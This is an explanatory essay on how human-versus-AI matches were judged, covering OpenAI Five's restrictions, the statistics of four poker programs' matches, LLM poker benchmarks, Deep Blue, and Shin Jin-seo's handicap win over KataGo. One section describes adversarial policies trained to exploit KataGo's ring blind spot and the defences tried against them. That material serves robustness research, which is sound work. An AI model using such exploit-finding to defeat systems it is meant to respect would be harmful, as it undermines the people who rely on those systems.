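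The small pool spared OpenAI some training and also let the program draft with a complete table of estimates, while its human opponents had to rely on judgement. In the first game against OG, the program's estimate rose from 52.8 to 65.1 per cent after OG's first pick, which The Game Haus' *DOTA 2* (2019) identified as Earthshaker.

The size of that jump is uncertain. The estimates came from games in which the program played both sides, and Berner and colleagues say that it played Earthshaker badly because it had trouble with the geometry of his main ability. Professionals rate the hero more highly. The program may have underestimated OG's chances because OG chose a hero that the program itself played badly.

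The evidence supports a claim that OpenAI Five reached top professional strength at Dota 2 with 17 heroes, one courier and no extra units. Calling it "superhuman" at that game is fair if the word means beating the reigning champions, but one team beat it ten times in the Arena, which counts against any stronger sense. Its strength at the full game is unknown.

### Why there were no illusions

OpenAI gave two explanations for the ban on illusions and summoned units, and they imply opposite things about who benefited.

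OpenAI's written explanation for the ban is technical. In July 2018, OpenAI described its remaining restrictions as "the last bits of the game we haven't integrated". The 2019 paper gives the same reason in more detail. The program issued one hero's actions at each step, and OpenAI left out those items to avoid the extra work of letting it control several units. By this account, the ban protected the program, because human players could otherwise have used illusions to confuse an opponent that had never faced them, or drafted heroes that depend on illusions.

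The developers gave the other explanation for banning illusions in a panel discussion before the OG match. According to The Game Haus, they said illusions would give OpenAI Five an unfair advantage over human players, because it could direct many units at once without delay, while even a very skilled person loses time switching between them.

There is better evidence that the technical reason was the actual motive, since OpenAI gave it in 2018 and repeated it in the paper. But the developers' prediction may also have been right, given how well AlphaStar had controlled many units at once. A version of OpenAI Five that played with illusions might have started out helpless against them and become better than any person after a few months' training. Only a match without the ban could have shown which side the ban favoured in April 2019.

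### "Basically cheating"

Another complaint concerned the information OpenAI Five received. In August 2018, Matthew Gault argued in *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating*, an article on Vice's technology site Motherboard, that the Benchmark wins depended on tight restrictions and "an inhuman advantage". Canaan and colleagues reported that Gault wanted the program to learn from the screen. Gault noted that tournaments had disqualified people for using mice programmed to carry out several commands at once, and compared the bots to a whole team with such mice "and telepathy".

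Like AlphaStar, OpenAI Five used a raw interface, which gave it about 16,000 values at each step, including the position, health, speed and attack damage of up to 189 units, the time left before abilities could be used again, and the items that visible heroes carried. A human player can find almost all of this, but often only by clicking on units one at a time. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* reported that the bots could also calculate the exact range of an attack, which people have to judge by eye.

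Berner and colleagues acknowledged the difference but explained that they wanted to study planning rather than vision, and that drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computing power required many times over. They also noted that the data omitted some small things that people can see. An early version, for example, received no information about areas where projectiles were raining down, and could react only after its heroes began to lose health. They did not think the differences introduced much bias into the comparison with people, but they reported no experiment that measured this bias.

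OpenAI Five reacted to unexpected events in 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and the program observed every fourth frame. An event could therefore happen one to four frames before the program observed it, and the program's response took effect four frames later, for a total of five to eight frames.

Berner and colleagues compare this with a human reaction time of about 250 milliseconds in laboratory tests, but admit that people are probably slower during a game. A person in such a test waits for one signal, while a Dota 2 player has to notice it among ten heroes and dozens of other units, possibly while looking at another part of the map. The program's delay was the same however busy the game became.

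Canaan and colleagues report that Mike Cook, an AI researcher who viewed the project favourably overall, thought the bots in the August 2018 games interrupted spells and combined their strongest abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people, despite the 200-millisecond delay. OpenAI had seen no change in the program's play when it raised the delay from 80 to 200 milliseconds, and concluded that its strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. But the program had an instant view of every visible unit at both delays, and this also helps with teamwork, because five copies of one network receiving almost the same data do not have to tell one another who is about to attack.

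By April 2019 the play looked more natural. Irpan thought the bots resembled players with excellent mechanics, and that their most striking moves were very difficult for a human but not impossible. He could judge only by eye, and there was no camera version of OpenAI Five for comparison. It is therefore harder than it was for AlphaStar to estimate how much of the winning margin came from the data feed.

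## Skill or luck: the poker matches

Critics of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five argued about data feeds and reaction times. Poker raises few such questions, because a player needs only the cards, the bets and time to think, and a person and a program can get these through the same screen. Luck is a much bigger problem, because a poker player can make better decisions for weeks and still lose money. A chess program that wins 28 games and loses none, by comparison, has clearly outplayed its opponent. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers tested four programs against professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em.

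### The game and its unit of score

Three of the four programs played heads-up, meaning with two players. Before each hand, one player puts in a forced bet called the small blind and the other puts in the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player gets two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three more rounds follow as the dealer turns over five public cards, first three together and then one at a time. A player can fold (give up the hand and the chips already bet), call (match the other player's bet) or raise. In no-limit poker, a player can raise by as much as all their remaining chips. If nobody folds, the player with the best five-card hand takes the chips.

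Players measure a win rate in big blinds per 100 hands. Researchers usually use thousandths of a big blind per hand, which are converted here by dividing by ten. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) write in *DeepStack* that a professional aims to win at least 5 big blinds per 100 hands. Someone who folds every hand loses 75, because the forced bet alternates between one big blind and half a big blind. The units are easy to confuse. In 2017, Carnegie Mellon University reported a rate of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands as "14.7 big blinds per game", which is a hundred times too high.

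### Why short matches are mostly luck

An advantage of 5 big blinds per 100 hands is an average of a twentieth of a big blind per hand. Many hands end with a loss of a blind or two, but a single hand can cost a player 200 big blinds. The standard deviation, the usual measure of this spread, is roughly the typical distance between the result of one hand and the average. In the heads-up matches below, it was about 14 big blinds or more.

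Good and bad luck partly cancel out over many hands. The standard error measures how much luck remains in the average:

standard error = spread of results per hand ÷ √(number of hands)

If the standard deviation is 14 big blinds per hand, the standard error after 10,000 hands is 14 big blinds per 100 hands, nearly three times a good professional's advantage. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, so halving it takes four times as many hands. A player with a true advantage of 5 big blinds per 100 hands would be behind about 45 per cent of the time after 1,000 hands, and about one time in six after 80,000.

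Researchers call a match result statistically significant at the 5 per cent level if two equally good players would produce one at least as extreme by luck less than 5 per cent of the time. In a long match, the average winnings must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

The table summarises the matches. Mirrored deals and AIVAT are two ways of removing luck from the score.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Program's result, big blinds per 100 hands | Luck reduced by | Money for the players |
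|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | Four leading heads-up specialists | 80,000 | Lost 9.2 | Mirrored deals | $100,000 |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals of mixed strength | 44,852 | Won 48.6 | AIVAT | 8,750 Canadian dollars, for the top three |
| Libratus, 2017 | Four leading heads-up specialists | 120,000 | Won 14.7 | Mirrored deals | $200,000 |
| Pluribus, 2019, one copy with five people | 13 professionals, five at a time | 10,000 | Won 4.8 | AIVAT | $50,000 |
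| Pluribus, 2019, five copies with one person | Two professionals, playing separately | 10,000 | Won 3.3 | AIVAT and replayed hands | $2,000 each, plus $2,000 for the better score |

### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

Tuomas Sandholm directed the development of Claudico at Carnegie Mellon University. In April and May 2015 it played 20,000 hands against each of four professionals, Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, at a casino in Pittsburgh.

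The organisers used mirrored deals, in which two human partners play the same cards from opposite sides. If Polk held a pair of aces against Claudico's kings, Les, in another room, held the kings against Claudico's aces. The program received each partner's good cards at the other table, so much of the luck cancelled out in the pair's combined score. Kim and Li formed the other pair.

The professionals finished $732,713 ahead in chips, which were only for keeping score. With a big blind of $100, they won 7,327 big blinds in 80,000 hands, or 9.16 per 100 hands. The university's press release, Spice and Watts (2015), *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*, called this a "statistical tie" because the lead was not statistically significant. Sandholm said "pulling off a statistical tie with them is a tremendous achievement".

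The arithmetic shows how close the result was to the threshold. The square root of 80,000 is about 283, so the standard error is the spread divided by 283. For a lead of 0.0916 big blinds per hand to be less than 1.96 standard errors, the spread must be more than

0.0916 × 283 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 13.2 big blinds per hand.

Ganzfried (2015) reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the professionals' lead was significant at the 90 per cent confidence level but not at 95 per cent. Under the usual test, this implies a standard deviation of about 13 to 16 big blinds per hand. With a standard deviation of 14.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the professionals' true advantage runs from about −1 to 19 big blinds per 100 hands.

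"Statistical tie" is therefore the wrong name for this result. A non-significant result means that the match could not rule out equal strength, but it also could not rule out an enormous advantage of 18 big blinds per 100 hands. To show that two players are about equal, researchers need an interval narrow enough to exclude every difference that matters, and this one was about 20 big blinds wide. The best single estimate was still a loss of 9 big blinds per 100 hands, nearly twice what a professional hopes to win.

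Later descriptions of Claudico's result were less favorable. Ganzfried, who had built the program with Sandholm and Noam Brown, called the match "a relatively decisive win for the humans". Moravčík and colleagues, who were working on a rival program, quoted a poker news site's phrase, "huge margin of victory", but also noted that 80,000 hands may be too few to distinguish players of considerably different skill. The thesis *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) described the result as "on the very edge of the statistical test", which is the most accurate of the three descriptions.

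The hands also suggest that skill explained part of the lead, though a significance test on the final score doesn't take into account how they were played. Claudico used a strategy computed in advance for a limited set of bet sizes, and it treated any other bet as one of the nearest sizes, so its calculations sometimes used the wrong amount of money at stake. In one hand it folded an ace and a four after putting in almost half its chips, because it had calculated as though it had bet much less. Polk considered this its biggest weakness, and Ganzfried warned that such errors add up against people who deliberately provoke them.

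The individual scores are less informative because mirrored deals remove luck only from a pair's total. Li won $529,033, Polk $213,671 and Kim $70,491, while Les lost $80,482, but Les may have received the worse half of the cards he shared with Polk. As pairs, Les and Polk won 3.3 big blinds per 100 hands, and Kim and Li won 15.

Claudico also changed during the match. Its developers noticed that it chose poor hands for its very large bluffs, so they removed the largest bets partway through. The results from the 80,000 hands therefore combine two versions of the program. Kim told Ganzfried afterwards that, by the players' analysis, Claudico had been making a profit on the largest bets.

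The payment formula rewarded each player for doing better than the other three. Everyone received $10,000, and the players shared another $60,000 in proportion to how far each finished above the lowest scorer. Li earned about $44,700 and Les $10,000. The total would have been the same if all four had lost heavily to Claudico, so they had money at stake individually but not as a team. The sums were also modest for players at this level. Ganzfried notes that Polk had won $740,000 from another professional in a 15,000-hand challenge.

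### DeepStack and the volunteers

Moravčík and colleagues, mostly at the University of Alberta, tested DeepStack online in November and December 2016. The International Federation of Poker helped them recruit 33 people from 17 countries who described themselves as professional players. The researchers asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks.

Three thousand hands would normally be far too few to separate skill from luck, so the researchers scored the match with a method called AIVAT. It uses an estimate of how many chips each position is worth to the program. When a card is dealt, AIVAT compares the estimated value of the program's position with the average over all the cards that could have come, and subtracts the difference from the program's score. If a lucky card was worth 6 big blinds more than average, AIVAT subtracts 6. The corrections average zero over all possible cards,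 so they favour neither side even when the estimates are poor, but better estimates remove more luck.

AIVAT treats the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, in the same way, because the researchers can look up their probabilities. It also averages over all the private cards the program could have held while making the same bets, since an opponent who cannot see those cards would have acted the same. It cannot correct for a person's choices, because nobody knows how often that person would have bluffed. *AIVAT* (2016), the paper that introduced the method, reported that it cut the standard deviation to a third, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands.

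AIVAT reduced the uncertainty even more for DeepStack. The program won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 22. AIVAT changed the estimate to 48.6 and cut the margin to 4. Without it, the researchers would have needed about 30 times as many hands, or roughly 1.4 million, to get a margin that small.

The individual players' raw scores were misleading. Among the 11 players who completed 3,000 hands, Martin Sturc had the best adjusted score. He won 51.5 big blinds per 100 hands in chips, but the AIVAT adjustment suggests he was lucky and should have lost about 7. Phil Laak lost 77 in chips and 21 after adjustment. DeepStack's advantage was statistically significant against ten of the 11 after adjustment, compared with only four in the raw scores.

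AIVAT can remove luck from the score, but it does not correct for weak opponents. Two of the 11 finishers lost about 100 big blinds per 100 hands, more than they would have lost by folding every hand. The six best finishers lost between 7 and 21. The weaker volunteers therefore account for much of the overall margin of nearly 50.

The prizes may have made this worse. Only the top three finishers won prizes (5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars), so a player who was doing badly had little reason to concentrate or continue, and 22 of the 33 players did not finish. Brown and Sandholm (2017) pointed out that DeepStack's opponents were not specialists in heads-up play. Brown and Sandholm were competitors of the DeepStack team, but the scores support their point.

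The match strongly supports the claim in the paper's abstract that DeepStack beat professional poker players with statistical significance. But DeepStack did not play the best heads-up players, so the match is weak evidence of how it would do against them.

### Libratus and its overnight repairs

In January 2017, Libratus, the successor to Claudico, played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four heads-up specialists: Kim, Les, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. It won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and finished ahead of each of them. Claudico had lost 9 big blinds per 100 hands less than two years earlier. Kim and Les played in both matches, which makes the comparison unusually direct.

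Brown and Sandholm gave a *p*-value of 0.0002, so luck alone would produce a result this extreme about once in 5,000 matches between equal players. That *p*-value implies a spread of about 14 big blinds per hand, within the range calculated for Claudico, whose match also used mirrored deals. The organisers did not need AIVAT because the margin was large and they could run 120,000 hands.

The calculation treats the hands as independent samples of the same contest. Brown and Sandholm acknowledged that both sides adapted during the match, and said they included the figure to give an idea of the variance. A lead almost three times what professionals consider sizable, held across 120,000 hands, would still be convincing if the true probability were ten times higher.

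At the end of each day, Libratus picked three opening-round bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from the sizes in its precomputed strategy. Overnight it used a supercomputer to calculate proper responses to them, and it added those that were ready by morning to its strategy. The professionals were looking for the kind of weakness that had hurt Claudico, but any they used heavily was likely to be fixed. Libratus also varied its own bet sizes at random by up to 8 per cent between hands, so the professionals had to keep adjusting.

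Libratus was therefore a stronger program on the last day than on the first. Human players also study between sessions, so the nightly repairs do not make the match unfair, but the result measures the program together with its nightly computing. Nobody knows how the first day's version would have done over all 120,000 hands without the repairs. Brown and Sandholm argue that the repairs would work against any opponent, because they corrected Libratus's own strategy and did not target the habits of these four people.

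The players shared $200,000. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest was divided according to how far each finished above the lowest scorer, as in the Claudico match.

Libratus has the best-supported claim of the four programs. It beat top heads-up specialists by a large margin over a long match. The claim covers only heads-up play in which each player starts every hand with 200 big blinds.

### Pluribus at a table of six

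Most people play poker at a table with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus for six-player no-limit hold'em. Their 2019 paper, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, describes two experiments of 10,000 hands each.

In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played against five people, chosen each day from a pool of 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The players used aliases, so they could study one another's habits without knowing who was who, but they knew which player was the program. Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5.

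Facebook AI, where Brown worked, put this at about $5 a hand if each chip were worth a dollar, and wrote that professionals consider it "a decisive margin of victory". But with that standard error, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to almost $10 a hand.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) report in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that the players accidentally played 13 more hands than planned. The researchers rightly left these hands out, but including them would have raised Pluribus's win rate from 4.77 to 5.09 big blinds per 100 hands. The 13 hands were worth about 33 big blinds to Pluribus, compared with 477 for the other 10,000, which shows how much luck remained even after AIVAT.

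The *p*-value of 0.028 came from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was better than its opponents. A two-tailed test also allows for the possibility that it was worse, and doubles the figure to 0.056, just above the 5 per cent level. A one-tailed test is defensible when researchers decided beforehand that they cared about only one direction. But if Ganzfried's figures come from a two-tailed test, the professionals' lead over Claudico would also have been significant in a one-tailed test. The two results are about equally strong evidence, so it is inconsistent to call one a tie and the other a decisive win.

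The other experiment put one person at a table with five copies of Pluribus. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands. Each received $2,000, and the one with the better score received another $2,000. Together they lost 3.3 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5, which is significant in either kind of test. Elias lost 4.0 and Ferguson 2.5, and Ferguson's loss alone was not significant.

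The researchers reduced the effect of luck further by replaying every hand with a sixth copy of Pluribus in the person's seat. A copy playing against five identical copies must break even on average, so comparing the person's score with the copy's on the same cards is close to a direct comparison of how well the two play.

In the experiment with five people at the table, a program could profit mainly from the weakest of them. If Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, the five people lost that amount between them, about 1 each on average, and the best of them may have won as much as Pluribus did. The researchers could not tell whether this happened, because AIVAT barely works for individual people in such a game and the players' separate scores were too uncertain. The result supports the claim that Pluribus was better than the average professional at the table, but not that it was better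 than all of them.

A person playing against five copies of Pluribus has no weak player to profit from. All five opponents share one unfamiliar style, which the program had practised against throughout its training. The copies could not deliberately cooperate, since Pluribus had no information about who its opponents were. This experiment tested only two people. One of them, Elias, had played against the program during its development and reported its mistakes, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

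The first experiment had the most carefully designed payment scheme of all the matches. Players earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, so nobody could lose money. The amount depended on their win rate, which the researchers had adjusted to remove some of the luck. Playing better earned more, within limits, as it does in an ordinary game. Players did not learn their adjusted scores until the end, so nobody who had fallen behind could respond by taking bigger risks.

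Together, the two experiments give reasonable support to Brown and Sandholm's claim that Pluribus is "stronger than top human professionals," because the program was ahead in both under quite different conditions. The evidence is much weaker than for Libratus, since it comes from a sixth as many hands and the lead was only about two standard errors in each experiment.

### What the matches did not test

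In all these matches, the players' chips were reset to a fixed amount before every hand, 200 big blinds in the heads-up games and 100 with Pluribus. Moravčík and colleagues call this variant "Doyle's Game", after the professional Doyle Brunson, who publicised it. Researchers like it because it makes every hand a fresh sample of the same game, as the standard error formula assumes.

The matches did not test play with far more than 200 big blinds or with very few. In an ordinary cash game, winners keep their chips on the table, so two players who have both been winning may face each other with far more than 200. In a tournament, players often have very few. The amount of chips changes the right strategy because it limits how much a player can win or lose on a hand.

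They also did not test how much money the programs could make from bad players. The three heads-up programs aimed at something close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average. In rock-paper-scissors, it means choosing each option a third of the time. This only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, while a person who noticed the habit would play paper and win every time.

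Poker differs from rock-paper-scissors because many mistakes cost money even against an equilibrium strategy, which is how Libratus and DeepStack won. But a program that does not adjust wins less than it could. Apart from its repairs, Libratus made almost no attempt to exploit its opponents. At a table of six, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing, so Pluribus's developers aimed only to beat people in practice. Pluribus still played a fixed strategy that did not adapt to its opponents. Brown and Sandholm explain that a player who shifts strategy to exploit someone becomes exploitable in turn. That is a good reason not to do it against experts, but professionals earn much of their income from weaker players, and a good professional might win more than Pluribus at a table with several beginners.

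A match score is also a poor guide to how badly a program might lose to someone who understood its weaknesses. Moravčík and colleagues tested this with a method called local best response, which uses a program's exact betting probabilities to search for profitable replies. Slumbot and Act1, two leading programs of 2016, were almost level when they played each other. The method won at least 402 big blinds per 100 hands from Slumbot and 330 from Act1, several times what they would have lost by folding every hand. It lost to DeepStack. This result doesn't prove that DeepStack had no weaknesses, because the method searches only a limited set of replies, but the match could not have provided this evidence.

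### Language models at poker

Recent tests use general-purpose language models, which learned from text and did not train specifically for poker. Some of these tests again include too few hands. In *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), each model played 100 hands against Slumbot. Qwen3-4B, a small model, won 1.5 big blinds per hand, while the much larger GPT-5 lost 0.7. Qwen3-4B's rate is 30 times what a good professional hopes to win. But if the standard deviation is 14 big blinds per hand, the standard error after 100 hands is 1.4, so the result is compatible with no skill. The testers also made a model check or call whenever they could not read its answer, which happened for about three in ten of Qwen3-4B's actions.

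*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) used a version of mirrored deals. The researchers ran 50 games with fixed cards, then repeated them with the players in opposite seats. *Poker Arena* (2026) tested seven models over 1,000 hands in 50 tournaments. It reported nine measures of play instead of one ranking, and four models each led on at least one measure. A thousand hands are too few to rank similar players by chips won, so they are probably better used to profile how the models play.

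Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) ran the most precise test, described in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*. They work for a company that sells poker training software, and their program, GTO Wizard AI, had beaten Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. In March 2026 they reported results for 14 models that each played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, scored with AIVAT. The best, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, with an error of 3. GPT-4, from 2023, lost 136, about twice as much as a player would lose by folding every hand. Newer models have come out since.

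AIVAT made these comparisons possible. Without it, a spread of 14 big blinds per hand would have left a standard error of about 20 big blinds per 100 hands after 5,000 hands, more than the best model's entire loss. Playing more hands would have been slow and expensive, since GPT-5.4's 5,000 took 636 hours and cost $1,915. Even with AIVAT, the top five models were too close to rank.

The loss of 16 and the 14.7 that four specialists lost to Libratus came against different opponents, so comparing them does not show that language models have nearly caught up with top professionals. Provost and colleagues tested no human players, and a professional might lose more or less than 14.7 to GTO Wizard AI.

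The benchmark also measures only some of the models' mistakes. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so a model loses chips for a plainly bad bet but not for being predictable. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3, when facing an opening raise, raised again only with its very best hands. An observant opponent could fold to those raises, but the model's score against GTO Wizard AI does not measure how many chips it would lose as a result.

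## Time to prepare and adapt: Deep Blue and KataGo

Every strong player has weaknesses, but a match can be long enough to rule out luck and still too short for the losing side to find them. A player who has studied the opponent beforehand starts the match knowing where to look. Without that preparation, a player has to learn during the match and may run out of games first.

Suppose a program wins 90 per cent of its games against a champion until the champion finds a flaw, and only 10 per cent after that. If finding the flaw takes ten games, the program will almost certainly win a five-game match. Over 100 games, the champion would win about one of the first ten and 81 of the other 90, or 82 per cent. Real flaws are seldom so clear-cut, but MaNa found one in AlphaStar during a single live game, and one team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row in the public Arena.

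Developers usually have more opportunity to study a champion than the champion has to study their program. The champion's games are public, often going back decades, while the developers can keep the program's games secret until the match.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Garry Kasparov lost 3½–2½ to IBM's Deep Blue in a six-game match in 1997, after beating an earlier version 4–2 the year before. Canaan and colleagues report his complaint that IBM should have made Deep Blue's earlier games available to him before the match. He had his own six games from 1996, but the 1997 machine was a new version.

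IBM's team prepared specifically for Kasparov. In a passage that Canaan and colleagues quote, Deep Blue's designers wrote that their opening work was "most extensive in those openings expected to arise" against him, but that "none of the Kasparov-specific preparation arose" in the 1997 match.

By that account, none of Deep Blue's moves came from the special preparation. The preparation may still have affected the match, because Kasparov avoided some of his usual openings. He began the third game by moving a pawn to d3, which grandmasters very rarely play as a first move, to take the program away from positions it might have prepared. Giving up his best openings puts a player at a disadvantage even if the opponent never uses its preparation. Nobody has measured how much this hurt Kasparov.

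The rules also let IBM's team change the program between games, and the team did so to correct weaknesses it had noticed. The program Kasparov faced in the sixth game was not exactly the one he had beaten in the first. He could adjust too, but he was studying an opponent that might change overnight. The poker professionals later had the same problem with Libratus, which also received repairs overnight.

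A one-point win in a six-game match is weak evidence of which side was stronger. IBM retired Deep Blue without a rematch, so Kasparov never got to play it after studying its games. A fairer match later supported the broader claim that a computer could beat the best human player. In 2006 the program Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2, although he had received a copy to practise against some weeks earlier.

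### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Researchers later gave a challenger far more time to prepare than Kasparov or Kramnik had. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes their attack on KataGo, a free Go engine that learned mainly by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

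KataGo's search is measured in visits, which roughly correspond to positions examined. Wang and colleagues estimated that 4,096 visits per move already made KataGo much stronger than the best human players.

Researchers trained a second program, called an adversary, against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. The adversary could make only legal moves. It learned only from its own side of these games, so its training rewarded beating KataGo rather than playing Go well. When choosing a move, it could run KataGo's network to predict the reply, but it could not inspect the network's internal values.

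The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. A Go game ends when both players pass, and the adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers then trained a new adversary, which exposed a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside. A human player would see the danger and save the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

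This adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, while using only 600 visits itself. KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, an online Go server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to win. Others have since used the method against KataGo and several other leading Go programs.

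Finding the weakness took about 2,200 days of computing on a single data-centre graphics card, or 14 per cent of what KataGo's training had used. Go players had practised and analysed games with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Once a program had found it, a person could learn to exploit it from the game records.

### Defences that helped in part

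KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped beating versions that searched even a little. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against one of the improved versions, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence over a longer period and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network from KataGo's. KataGo's developer had suggested that its network judged whether groups were safe by a local method that failed on large rings, so they used a vision transformer, which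 can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

The table gives the results when an adversary had trained against each version.

| Version attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97 per cent |
| The same version | 1,000,000 | 82 per cent |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47 per cent |
| The same version | 100,000 | 17.5 per cent |
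| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 per cent |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 per cent |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 per cent |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78 per cent |

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The 2022 version lost 82 per cent of its games at a million visits, while the May 2024 version lost 56 per cent with far less searching. But the rates did not fall steadily, because each depends on how good an adversary the researchers managed to train. The 17.5 per cent result comes from only 40 games.

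KataGo quickly learned to resist any particular adversary, but new ones kept finding variations that it handled badly. Most of these still used a ring of stones. To people, the variations looked nearly the same and were no harder to defend against. The vision transformer also lost, which showed that KataGo's type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspected self-play training, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have reason to explore such positions.

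### What "superhuman" can still mean

A forum post explaining the first attack, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, argued that strong human players could now beat the strongest programs. The title is correct if "superhuman" means that no person can beat the program. But the adversary that beat KataGo loses to amateurs, because its strategy works only against opponents with KataGo's blind spot. KataGo beats those amateurs easily.

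An Elo difference cannot describe the adversary's strength relative to KataGo. Its 97.3 per cent score against KataGo would put it about 620 points above, while its losses to amateurs would put it far below. Elo ratings rely on the assumption that a player who beats a strong opponent will usually beat weaker ones too, which is not true of the adversary.

KataGo is still superhuman in the sense that it plays ordinary Go far better than any person, so users can rely on it to analyse professional games. But "superhuman" is misleading when it implies that the program will hold up against someone looking for ways to beat it. That ability matters more for an AI system that has to guard something or trade against rivals.

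Some readers may object that the attack was unfair, since no human champion has to face an opponent who has practised against a frozen copy of them. People might have blind spots too, if anyone could search for them in the same way. But people can also adapt, and novices can learn to defend against the ring attack after a short explanation, while KataGo needed further training and still failed against new versions of the attack. KataGo's fixed state was part of the match conditions, and developers commonly release AI systems in that state.

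### Shin Jin-seo and the two stones

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo and KataGo played a match of ordinary Go under conditions meant to help the human. Shin started each game with two black stones on the board, and KataGo then made the first move.

In an even game, Black moves first and White usually receives 6.5 or 7.5 points in compensation. Shin's two-stone advantage was estimated at 17 to 18.5 points, more than twice that compensation. That is a large head start at the top level, where players often win by a few points.

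The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. In a game of 290 moves, KataGo would make about 145 and use at most about 48 minutes. But it ran on four powerful graphics cards, and 20 seconds was probably enough for far more than 4,096 visits. The handicap stones therefore probably helped Shin more than the time limits did.

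Shin had also been able to study his opponent, because anyone can download KataGo. According to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), he had never beaten AI with two stones in training, only with three. He lost the first game on 17 July. KataGo's third move surprised him so much that he felt his preparation had been useless, and he later said he had wanted to ask for a restart. A small mistake on move 90 then let KataGo take control.

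Two days later Shin changed his approach. He chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that quickly settled a large part of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and he avoided fights where he could. At one stage he thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points. In the deciding game on 21 July, he again protected his territory and won by 11.5 points.

KataGo still outplayed Shin in both of those games. If the stones were worth 17 to 18.5 points, it recovered about 13 points in the second game and about six in the third. Shin may have lost some of those points by playing safely to protect his lead, so these figures do not measure the difference in skill exactly.

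A one-game match would have ended in a defeat that seemed to confirm Shin's training record. With three games, he could use what he had learned from the first. But three games are too few to establish that two stones make the sides equal. If his true chance of winning each game were only 25 per cent, he would still win at least two of three about one time in six.

His plan was ordinary Go, unlike the ring attack, so his win does not suggest that he had found a new blind spot. He did not test the old one, so his win is also not evidence of whether KataGo's developers had fixed it.

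### Which reports mentioned the stones

The two-stone handicap was public. It appeared in the headline of 이 (2026), *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, on 1 July, and in that of 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, after the second game. 천 called Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, "albeit" with a two-stone handicap.

Chinese-language coverage of the final also reported the condition. 观察者网 mentioned it in the headline and warned that the match had not been on equal terms. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) left it out of the headline but reported the stones and both time limits in the article.

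PC Gamer called Shin the first human to win a series against an advanced AI engine and did not mention the handicap stones in its headline or opening lines. In an online discussion of the match, a user named CobraCommander quoted an article's sentence about the handicap, and another reader replied that the headline had led them to assume the games were even.

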